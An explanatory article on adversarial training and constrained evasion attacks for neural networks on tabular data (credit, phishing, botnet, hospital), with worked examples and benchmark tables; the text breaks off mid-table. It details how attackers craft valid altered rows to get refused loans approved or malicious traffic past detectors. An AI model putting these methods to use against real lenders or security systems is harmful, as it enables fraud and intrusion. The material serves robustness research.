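# Adversarial training for neural networks on tabular data: when it raises accuracy under attack and when it destroys it

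## What is Madry-style adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make it fail. The standard form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which developed it on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks that read table rows, such as loan applications or records of network traffic, with very uneven results.

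An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). On every network they studied, they could make correctly classified images misclassified with changes that people can hardly see. Random noise does far less harm, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When they covered digits in noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, about half were still classified correctly, whereas far smaller changes chosen against a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero.

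Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why this works. Suppose a model adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Random nudges to the features mostly cancel out, but an attacker can nudge every feature slightly in whichever direction hurts the model. Those nudges add up, so with hundreds of features their total effect can be large even though each nudge is small.

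### The objective

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put a second problem inside that one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct label, drawn from the population D that the data represent, and 𝔼 is the average over that population (in practice, over the training set). The attacker adds δ, which has one number for each feature of x, to the input. The perturbation budget ε caps ‖δ‖∞, the largest absolute entry in δ, so the attacker can change every feature at once, each by up to ε. Other studies instead cap the L2 norm of δ, which is the straight-line distance between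 the original and changed inputs.

The inner maximum is over the allowed changes to each input, with the weights fixed, so solving it means finding the most damaging change, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is over the weights, and solving it means finding those for which that worst case is least bad. If the inner maximum is small for some input, no allowed change can do much damage there. The formulation is appealing because it describes protection against every attack within the budget, whereas earlier defences targeted particular attacks.

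Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network of substantial size. Training instead relies on a search that finds a bad change, with no proof that it is the worst one. The guarantee in the formula therefore doesn't extend to the trained network, whose robustness has to be tested by experiment.

### One training step

The search that Mądry and colleagues use is the projected gradient descent attack, or PGD. One step of training runs as follows.

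1. The training program takes a batch of inputs and moves each one to a random point within its budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each feature whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every feature by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction.
3. If a feature now lies further than ε from its original value, the program returns it to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
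4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection a set number of times, with a fresh gradient each time.
5. It computes the loss on the altered inputs, keeping their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

The altered inputs have then served their purpose. When the same example comes round again, the weights have changed, and the program searches afresh.

In symbols, one round of the search is

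$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step relative of PGD: it starts at the original input and takes a single step of size ε. It is cheap. PGD with seven steps needs seven extra passes through the network for each weight update, so training takes roughly eight times the computation.

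If the training attack takes too few steps, or its steps are too small, it can't reach the edge of the budget. A stated budget is therefore only an upper limit on the perturbations used in training. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on census records with a nominal ε of 0.3, but their training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original row. As they point out, it could move a feature by at most 0.10.

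The weight update treats the altered input as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attacker's best choice of input. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient taken at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments.

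Madry-style adversarial training also relies on the claim that PGD is a good enough attack. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that search without gradients, and the evidence comes from two image datasets. FGSM was a poor substitute for PGD at large budgets, because networks trained on its output overfitted to the narrow set of changes it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

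### A step worked by hand

Take a lender's model with two features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: the amount an applicant requests and the income the applicant states. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model be a logistic regression with the score

z = 4 × amount − 3 × income − 0.5

and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) be its probability that the lender should refuse. The applicant's row is (0.60, 0.50), and the correct answer is to refuse. On this row z is 0.40 and p is 0.599, so the model refuses, and its loss, −ln p, is 0.513. Set ε to 0.10 and α to 0.08.

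Suppose the random start is (0.55, 0.53), where p is 0.527. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is (p − 1) times the weights, or (−1.89, 1.42). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the amount by 0.08 and raises the income by 0.08, giving (0.47, 0.61). Both values are now outside their allowed ranges, 0.50 to 0.70 for the amount and 0.40 to 0.60 for the income, so the projection returns them to (0.50, 0.60). At that point z is −0.30, the loss is 0.854 and p is 0.426, so the model approves a loan it should refuse.

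More steps would not strengthen the attack here because, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, a single gradient-sign step already finds the worst change for logistic regression. That change moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.10 × 7 = 0.70, the distance from 0.40 to −0.30. In a neural network, the gradient's direction varies from point to point, so PGD recomputes it at each step.

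One step of gradient descent at the altered row, with a learning rate of 0.1, then moves the weights from 4 and −3 to about 4.03 and −2.97, and the constant from −0.5 to −0.44. The probability of refusal at that row rises from 0.426 to 0.448. The model's answer is still wrong, but training makes thousands of such corrections.

### How to score a model, with and without an attack

A model of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a row counts as a member of the critical class. The critical class is the one whose members an attacker wants to disguise: here, loans that the lender should refuse. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the model sorts 100 applications like this:

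| | Model refuses | Model approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 loans to refuse | 16 | 4 |
| 80 loans to approve | 8 | 72 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs. Over the whole table, 88 of the 100 predictions (16 + 72) are correct, so clean accuracy is 88%. Recall is the share of the critical class that the model correctly identifies, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that are correct, which is 16 of 24, or 67%. Some studies compute clean accuracy on the critical class alone, which makes it equal to recall.

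Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If an attack gets 10 of the 16 caught loans approved, the model still catches 6 of the 20, so robust accuracy on the critical class is 30%. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain that any measured value is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed where the tested one failed.

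None of these figures is safe on its own. A model that refuses everybody has 100% recall, and no attack can ever get a bad loan past it, so its robust accuracy on the critical class is 100% too. It is also useless. Precision falls to 20% and gives it away. So does the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which draws on all four cells of the table. With TP and FN for the critical rows that the model catches and misses, and TN and FP for the other rows that it passes and wrongly flags,

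$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1. The table above gives 1,120/1,708, or about 0.66. If a model always predicts the same class, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the MCC is 0 by convention.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random member of the critical class scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means that the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means that it is perfect. If two bad loans score 0.45 and 0.40 and two good ones score 0.30 and 0.10, the AUC is 1, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the model approves all four. A network can therefore give every row the same label and still rank the rows well.

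### The 2017 results on images

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and to 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixels run from 0 to 255. The table shows the adversarially trained networks' accuracy against an attacker with full access to them.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
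|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

For comparison, the MNIST network had 99.2% clean accuracy after standard training, but only 6.4% under FGSM, the weakest attack in the table. Adversarial training clearly succeeded on the digits but only partly on the photographs, where robust accuracy stayed below 50% and clean accuracy was well short of the 95.2% that standard training reached. The adversarially trained networks were at least as accurate at smaller attack budgets as at the training ε, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped steeply soon beyond that ε. Network size also mattered, as very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every input the same label.

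Later models have surpassed these figures. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, has 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set that record in *MeanSparse* (2024), and it still stood when Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (2026).

### Online training and fixed augmentation

The procedure above, which searches for damaging changes against the current weights at every step, is online adversarial training. A procedure that takes less computation is often called adversarial training too. A researcher trains a model, attacks it once, adds the altered rows to the training data and trains again on the enlarged set. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this "offline" adversarial training and uses altered examples from a separate, already trained network.

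Refreshing the adversarial examples during training predates PGD. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues computed new FGSM examples against the current model throughout training and weighted them equally with unaltered inputs in the loss. Their digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

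A fixed set of adversarial examples captures the mistakes of one model, and the retrained model will make different ones. In the experiments in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), retraining on a fixed set protected a network against those same examples about 90% of the time, but a new attack on the retrained network found new ones without much difficulty.

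Papers do not always make clear which procedure they used. For example, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as a defence that "augments datasets with perturbed examples" and cites the 2017 paper for it, but that description would fit either procedure. Readers can tell which one was used if the methods section states whether the attack runs again each time the weights change.

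## What changes when the input is a table row instead of an image?

On an image, the perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can go. It also keeps the altered picture meaningful, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has shifted by a few shades. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, explains that this works because every pixel is a continuous number on the same fixed scale. The columns of a table don't share these properties. Most points within a small distance of a real loan application are not possible loan applications, and some of the possible ones describe a different applicant.

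### Why a small ball fits tables badly

A neural network often receives a categorical column in one-hot form, as a set of 0/1 columns with a 1 for the category that applies. Changing a card from Visa to Mastercard switches one of these columns from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the largest single change is 1 and the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. If ε is 0.1 on the largest change, the ball contains no row with a different card, but it does contain impossible rows, such as one whose card is 0.92 Visa and 0.07 Mastercard. PGD readily produces such rows because it treats every column as a continuous number. For the same reason, it produces fractional counts, such as 3.4 dots in a web address.

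Some columns are outside the attacker's control. A borrower can ask for a smaller loan or overstate an income, but can't edit the credit bureau's records. Columns also depend on each other. A web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it, and a monthly instalment follows from the loan's amount, interest rate and term. An attack that changes each column separately will almost always break such relations.

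The meaning of ε depends on how the researcher scales the columns. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 20,000. Adding one applicant with an income of 2 million and rescaling raises that to 200,000 for everybody. Other researchers divide each column by its standard deviation, which gives ε a different meaning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, used standardised budgets of up to 0.50 and acknowledges that the largest may be unrealistic for some network features.

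Even a valid change to a table row can change the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". A lender would now be right to refuse the loan, so a model that switches to refusal has not made a mistake. Researchers can usually assume that a small perturbation to an image leaves the correct label unchanged, but with tables they have to check that assumption column by column.

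### The constrained set

The usual remedy is to keep the distance limit and add explicit rules. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, proposed a small language for writing them. It covers four kinds of feature constraint: columns that must stay fixed, lower and upper bounds, types (continuous, integer or categorical), and relations between columns. Write Ω for all the rules of a dataset and x ⊨ Ω for "row x satisfies them". The changes open to an attacker are then

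$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \models \Omega\}$$

where p says which distance is in use. This set takes the place of the plain ball in the attacker's half of the objective that Mądry and colleagues proposed. It is always a subset of the ball, so a perfect attacker could never do more damage with the rules than without them. Finding the damaging changes becomes much harder, though.

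A loan row shows why. Take a loan of 10,000 at 12% a year over 36 months. With L for the amount, r for the monthly rate (here 0.01) and T for the number of months, the instalment is

$$I = \frac{L\,r\,(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T - 1}$$

which comes to 332.14. Suppose the lender sets the rate and offers terms of 36 or 60 months, and the borrower chooses the amount and the term. If the borrower asks for 9,500 instead, the instalment has to become 315.54. A row that pairs 9,500 with the old 332.14 is not a loan that anyone could have taken out, and a simple consistency check would catch it before the model saw it. If the borrower keeps the 10,000 and takes 60 months, the instalment has to be 222.44.

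If we plot the instalment against the amount, the valid rows at this rate form two separate straight lines, one for each term. PGD moves both columns by the same scaled step and then clips each to its own range, so it lands on a line only by chance. It also can't move from one line to the other in small steps, because every row in between is invalid.

### How attacks follow the rules

The 2021 paper's gradient attack, Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD), turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row gets further from satisfying it.

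| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| both A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| either A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

If the attack proposes an amount of 9,500 with an instalment of 320, the penalty is 320 − 315.54 = 4.46, before scaling. CPGD then runs PGD on the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

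where ℓ is the ordinary loss, h(x) the model's output and y the correct label. Each step therefore tries to fool the model and to keep the row valid at the same time.

Gradient attacks didn't work very well on table rows in tests by Simonetto and colleagues. On a credit-scoring network, plain PGD changed the model's answer for 22.2% of the rows, but none of the altered rows was valid. When they ran PGD and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid row nearby, the solver found one for only 2.4% of the rows, and the network classified all of those correctly. CPGD, which adds a penalty for each constraint a row violates, reached a success rate of 9.85%. On botnet data with 360 relations between columns, CPGD never succeeded, and they suggest this is because hundreds of penalties pull the search in different and sometimes opposite directions.

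*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), an improved version of CPGD with four changes.

1. It searches from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.
2. It begins with a large step, 2ε, and halves it when progress stalls. That happens if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value found hasn't improved since the last check.
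3. It gives each move some momentum by adding part of the previous one.
4. After each step it repairs the row. Wherever a rule defines one column by a formula over the others, the attack overwrites that column with the formula's value, so an instalment of 320 on a 9,500 loan becomes 315.54.

The attack's adaptive step and its repair matter on different datasets. On the credit data, the TabTransformer network had 27.1% robust accuracy against the full attack and 38.3% when the repair was switched off. The repair made no real difference on the phishing or hospital data, but the adaptive step did. Without it, the robust accuracy of another network, TabNet, rose from 10.2% to 42.3% on the hospital data.

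The second attack from 2021, the Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack (MOEVA), needs only the model's scores and the list of rules, not gradients, so it also works on random forests. It starts with many copies of the original row, which is already valid. In each generation it combines columns from pairs of rows, randomly alters some of the columns an attacker can change, and scores the results on the model's probability for the critical class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. It keeps the rows with the best trade-offs among the three and repeats. In the 2021 tests, MOEVA fooled the credit network on 97.5% of rows and the botnet network on 100%.

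MOEVA is slow, so the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. On TabNet with credit data, CAA took 23 seconds, against 68 for MOEVA alone. CAA also finds more adversarial examples than either attack does alone. In results that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy pooled over four datasets and five architectures, each attack fooled a model on hundreds of rows where the other failed.

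### The benchmark and its scoring rules

Much of the evidence on tabular adversarial training comes from TabularBench, a benchmark that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built around the CAA attack. It has five datasets, each with its own critical class.

| Dataset | Critical class | Share of rows | Rows | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | phishing addresses | 50% | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
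| LCLD | loans to reject | 20% | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| CTU | botnet traffic | 0.7% | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | intensive-care patients who die | 8.6% | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
| Malware | malicious programs | about half | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

The credit data, LCLD, come from the lending platform Lending Club and contain only loans that it granted. The "loans to reject" are those that borrowers failed to repay. The lender controls 19 of the features, so the attack is not allowed to change them. In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are fixed. It is hard to say who would want to make a dying patient look likely to survive, so the results on the hospital data are easier to read as a test of how sensitive the networks are to changes in their input.

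The benchmark trains five kinds of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to build representations of the categorical columns. TabNet chooses which columns to focus on at each of several steps. RLN (Regularization Learning Networks) learns how strongly to shrink its weights, which leaves most of them near zero. STG (Stochastic Gates) learns random on/off gates that select columns. VIME (Value Imputation and Mask Estimation) is first trained on rows with some values hidden. With standard training, all five rank rows about as well as XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees.

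The scoring rules are as follows.

- The benchmark attacks only rows of the critical class, and only those that the model already classifies correctly. Its clean accuracy is therefore recall.
- The altered row must lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original.
- An attack succeeds on a row only if the result is misclassified, within the budget and valid under every rule.
- If the result is invalid, the benchmark puts the original row back and counts it as correctly classified.

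An L2 budget of 0.5 is larger than it may look. If the columns run from 0 to 1, it lets an attacker move one column across half its range or 25 columns by 0.1 each. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is well established. They point out that there are other ways to measure how noticeable a change is, but that nobody has compared them with one another or with human judgement.

Counting invalid rows as failed attacks makes sense for a system that checks its inputs, but it also makes a model look safe when the attack is bad at producing valid rows.

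### What the choice of attack changes

The benchmark directly compares an attack that ignores the rules with CAA, running both on every network and scoring them in the same way. The table shows the results for networks with standard training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under the unconstrained attack and robust accuracy under CAA, all in per cent.

| Architecture | URL | LCLD | CTU | WiDS |
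|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 / 82.5 / 8.9 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 7.9 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 75.5 / 74.6 / 45.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 / 90.1 / 10.8 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 97.8 / 94.0 | 77.5 / 77.1 / 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 / 53.3 / 49.5 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 2.4 | 95.1 / 95.1 / 40.8 | 72.3 / 71.3 / 50.3 |
| STG | 93.3 / 59.6 / 58.0 | 66.4 / 66.4 / 53.6 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 77.6 / 77.3 / 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 / 29.9 / 11.0 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 0.4 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 0.0 | 79.7 / 73.1 / 5.3 |

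On the credit data, the unconstrained attack leaves TabTransformer at its clean accuracy of 69.5%, while CAA reduces it to 7.9%. The unconstrained attack produced no valid row that fooled the network, and the scoring rules counted every invalid row as a failed attack. Anyone choosing an architecture for credit scoring by its accuracy under the unconstrained attack would pick TabTransformer and rank STG last, even though STG is the only one of the five networks that keeps most of its accuracy under CAA. On phishing addresses, the gap in accuracy between the two attacks is less than two points for STG and more than 70 for TabTransformer.

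The botnet column shows that respecting the rules isn't enough to make an attack a reliable test either. CAPGD accounts for all 360 relations, yet Simonetto and colleagues report that it never succeeded on this dataset against any of the five networks. MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0% and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%. With only the gradient attack, TabNet would have looked almost perfectly robust, even though it fails on every row under MOEVA. The nonzero accuracies in that column may also overstate robustness, since RLN and VIME dropped to zero when the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, although TabTransformer and STG held up.

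CAA itself misses some adversarial examples within its budget. On the credit data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA is 23.8% at a budget of 0.25, 7.9% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 1.0, but it rises to 7.1% at 5.0. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 1.0 is also allowed at 5.0, so CAA must have missed some successful changes at the larger budget.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, separated the effects of the different rules. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers on the Lending Club data, held the budget constant, and counted the altered rows that were valid and changed the model's answer. An unconstrained attack followed by a filter for valid rows left 3.7 such rows, averaged over three runs. The count rose to 2,071 when the attack recomputed the instalment after every step, and to 2,832 when it also left unchanged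 the columns that a borrower can't edit. Freezing those columns helped the attack because changes to them had been breaking other rules. With them frozen, the share of altered rows that were valid rose from 78% to 100%.

On a dataset of online payments, the same restriction had the opposite effect. Repairing the one-hot columns raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing the columns that a fraudster can't edit cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the payment model relies mostly on information outside the attacker's control, which gives it real protection, whereas the credit model relies on what borrowers report about themselves. These figures don't cover attacks that change a row's category. The repair sets the highest column in each one-hot block to 1 and the rest to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the original category can't fall below 0.9 and no other can rise above 0.1, so the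 repair always restores the original.

### Unsettled practice

There is no generally accepted way to test tabular models. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the literature as fragmented because most researchers work on a single application, such as intrusion detection or credit scoring. They also argue that satisfying the formal constraints is not enough to make an input realistic. An applicant who slightly raises their stated income may satisfy every constraint and still arouse suspicion if the income no longer fits the declared expenses.

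Researchers disagree about whether a test that ignores the rules for valid rows makes a model look more or less robust than it is. TabularBench says that such a test overstates robustness, while *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may overstate vulnerability. Both can be right, because the direction of the error depends on how invalid rows are scored. TabularBench counts them as failed attacks, so an attack that produces many of them makes the model look more robust than it is. If they count as successful attacks instead, the model's score drops because of mistakes on rows that could never exist.

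Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that measures how far each altered row is from the original, adds penalties for broken one-hot columns, and gives less weight to attacks whose changes exceed a plausible distance. They tested it on a tree-based model that detects network intrusions. An unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it used absurd rows, including one with a value of 247,739 in a column that can only be 0 or 1. AURORA's adjustment reduced the figure to 0.12%. A version of the same attack that rounded its output to valid types and categories changed 42.9% of predictions, and that figure stayed the same after the adjustment.

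AURORA also combines its measurements into a score from 0 to 100. In the worst-case assessment, the model scored 73 ("robust") against the unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") against attacks suited to tables. A model can therefore look robust if it is tested only with unconstrained attacks, even though AURORA discounts bad attacks. Silva and colleagues also had to choose a threshold for a plausible distance, which they based on the medians of the numerical columns and the number of categorical ones. The tool doesn't yet check relations between columns, so it would accept a loan with the wrong instalment.

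The rules in TabularBench come from people who studied each dataset, and the bounds on the credit features are the smallest and largest values in the training data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) instead uses CaFA, which finds combinations of values that never occur in the data, forbids them, and uses a logic solver to move altered rows back to valid ones. This saves labour, but it may forbid a valid combination that is missing from the data by chance. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest valid change that fools the model, so its results don't translate directly into robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

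Many studies still skip or simplify the rules. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests cybersecurity classifiers with five attacks, all unconstrained, and according to the paper, some of the altered records could not come from real network traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a simpler attack related to CAPGD and lets the attacker change every feature.

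## On which datasets and architectures does it help, and on which does it fail?

Adversarial training made most of the networks in the main tabular experiment harder to fool, but it made a few much less accurate on clean data. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues trained each of the five TabularBench architectures on four of the benchmark's datasets, once in the standard way and once against PGD, and attacked all the networks with CAA. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by at least 19 points in ten of the 20 comparisons and lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 96 points in four.

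### The training recipe

The doctoral thesis that collects this work, Simonetto (2024), *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, describes the training in most detail. PGD alters half of each batch and leaves the other half alone, and the network learns from both halves at once. For a batch of m rows, of which PGD alters the first k, the loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left[\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\big(h(\mathrm{PGD}(x_i,y_i)),\,y_i\big) + \sum_{i=k+1}^{m} \ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right]$$

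where h is the network, ℓ the ordinary loss and λ the weight on the altered rows. With k = m/2 and λ = 1, as in the thesis, this is a plain average over the batch. In the 2017 procedure the network learned only from altered inputs, so this is a milder version.

The search also differs in that it limits the L2 distance and takes steps of a fixed length in the direction of the gradient. If the gradient for two columns is (3, 4), the step moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, whereas the 2017 search would move both by the same amount. PGD also ignores the feature constraints during training, so many of the rows the network learns from could not exist. CAA tests the network only with valid rows.

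*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the training budget as 4/255, or about 0.016. Example code in the TabularBench documentation rescales numerical columns to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.016 lets PGD change a column by at most 1.6% of its range. CAA's budget of 0.5 is roughly 32 times larger, so any large gain means that the training also protected the model against changes much larger than those used in training.

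The 2024 study probably kept this budget for at least some of its networks. For the three architectures in both versions, clean accuracy after adversarial training on the phishing and botnet data is the same in each version, and robust accuracy differs by at most 0.1 points.

In the 2023 version, the researchers searched for the settings, such as size and learning rate, that gave each network the best AUC, then reused them for adversarial training. If the 2024 study did the same, some of the failures might have occurred because the settings suited only standard training.

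### The datasets and networks

In the phishing data, the networks' inputs include the length of each address, counts of characters and words such as "www", and facts from outside services, such as the site's page rank. Seven of the 14 relations between columns are inequalities, and the other seven are conditions; for example, an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

The credit data that Simonetto and colleagues started with had 151 columns. They dropped columns with values missing for more than 30% of loans and columns that a lender would not know at the time of the application. They used 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing.

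The botnet data describe packets, bytes and connection times on common network ports. Two of the 360 relations involve 90 columns each, because the totals of packets sent and received must balance. Another 34 cap the average packet size at 1,500 bytes, and the remaining 324 keep minimums, maximums and sums in the right order. The test set has 55,000 rows, but only about 400 are botnet traffic, so a difference of 0.2 points in the results is a single row.

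With standard training, the five networks rank rows about equally well. Simonetto and colleagues report in *TabularBench* that the networks' AUC on the credit data ranges from 0.709 for STG to 0.722 for TabNet, compared with 0.723 for XGBoost. TabNet has the highest AUC of the five on the phishing, credit and botnet data, so nothing in its results under standard training suggested that adversarial training would harm it.

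### The 20 comparisons

Accuracies in the table are percentages of the critical class. "Before" refers to standard training and "after" to adversarial training. The last column is the change in robust accuracy under CAA, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (URL) | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.9 | 8.9 | 56.7 | +47.8 |
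| | RLN | 94.4 | 95.2 | 10.8 | 56.2 | +45.4 |
| | VIME | 92.5 | 93.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 | +20.3 |
| | STG | 93.3 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 90.0 | +32.0 |
| | TabNet | 93.4 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 91.8 | +80.8 |
| Credit (LCLD) | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 | +62.4 |
| | RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | +63.0 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 | +8.0 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 | −41.5 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
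| Botnet (CTU) | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| | RLN | 97.8 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 97.1 | +3.1 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 94.0 | +53.2 |
| | STG | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 | −0.2 |
| | TabNet | 96.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Hospital (WiDS) | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 77.3 | 45.9 | 65.1 | +19.2 |
| | RLN | 77.5 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 66.6 | +5.7 |
| | VIME | 72.3 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 52.1 | +1.8 |
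| | STG | 77.6 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 45.2 | −18.6 |
| | TabNet | 79.7 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 58.4 | +53.1 |

The effect of adversarial training depends on both the dataset and the architecture. STG gains 32 points of robust accuracy on phishing addresses and loses 41.5 on loans. The credit data produce two of the largest gains in the table and two of the four failures. However, TabTransformer, RLN and VIME never lose robust accuracy, and no network loses any on the phishing data.

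### Large gains

The clearest example of successful adversarial training is on the credit data. Out of 1,000 loans that a lender should refuse, RLN with standard training refuses 683, but none under the CAA attack. After adversarial training, RLN refuses 695 without an attack and 630 under CAA. TabTransformer, also adversarially trained, refuses 739 without an attack and 703 under CAA.

On these data, adversarial training also reversed the architectures' robustness ranking. STG was by far the most robust after standard training. A lender who chose it for that reason and then added adversarial training would have had 12.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.3% for TabTransformer.

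Adversarial training makes all five networks more accurate under attack on phishing addresses. But attacks still make TabTransformer and RLN miss about 40% of the addresses they had caught, compared with less than 10% for STG and TabNet.

TabNet's clean accuracy also rises on the phishing and hospital data, to 99.5% and 98.4%. Simonetto and colleagues describe clean accuracy as stable outside the failures, which hardly fits a rise of almost 19 points on the hospital data. Clean accuracy here is recall, which a network can raise just by flagging more rows, so these two gains need checking against precision.

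The size of a gain also depends on how hard the attacker searches. In the 2023 version, Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA, the evolutionary half of CAA, with its usual number of calls to the model and then with four times as many. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Standard training, usual search | Adversarial training, usual search | Standard training, larger search | Adversarial training, larger search |
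|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 18.2 | 56.8 | 5.6 | 41.5 |
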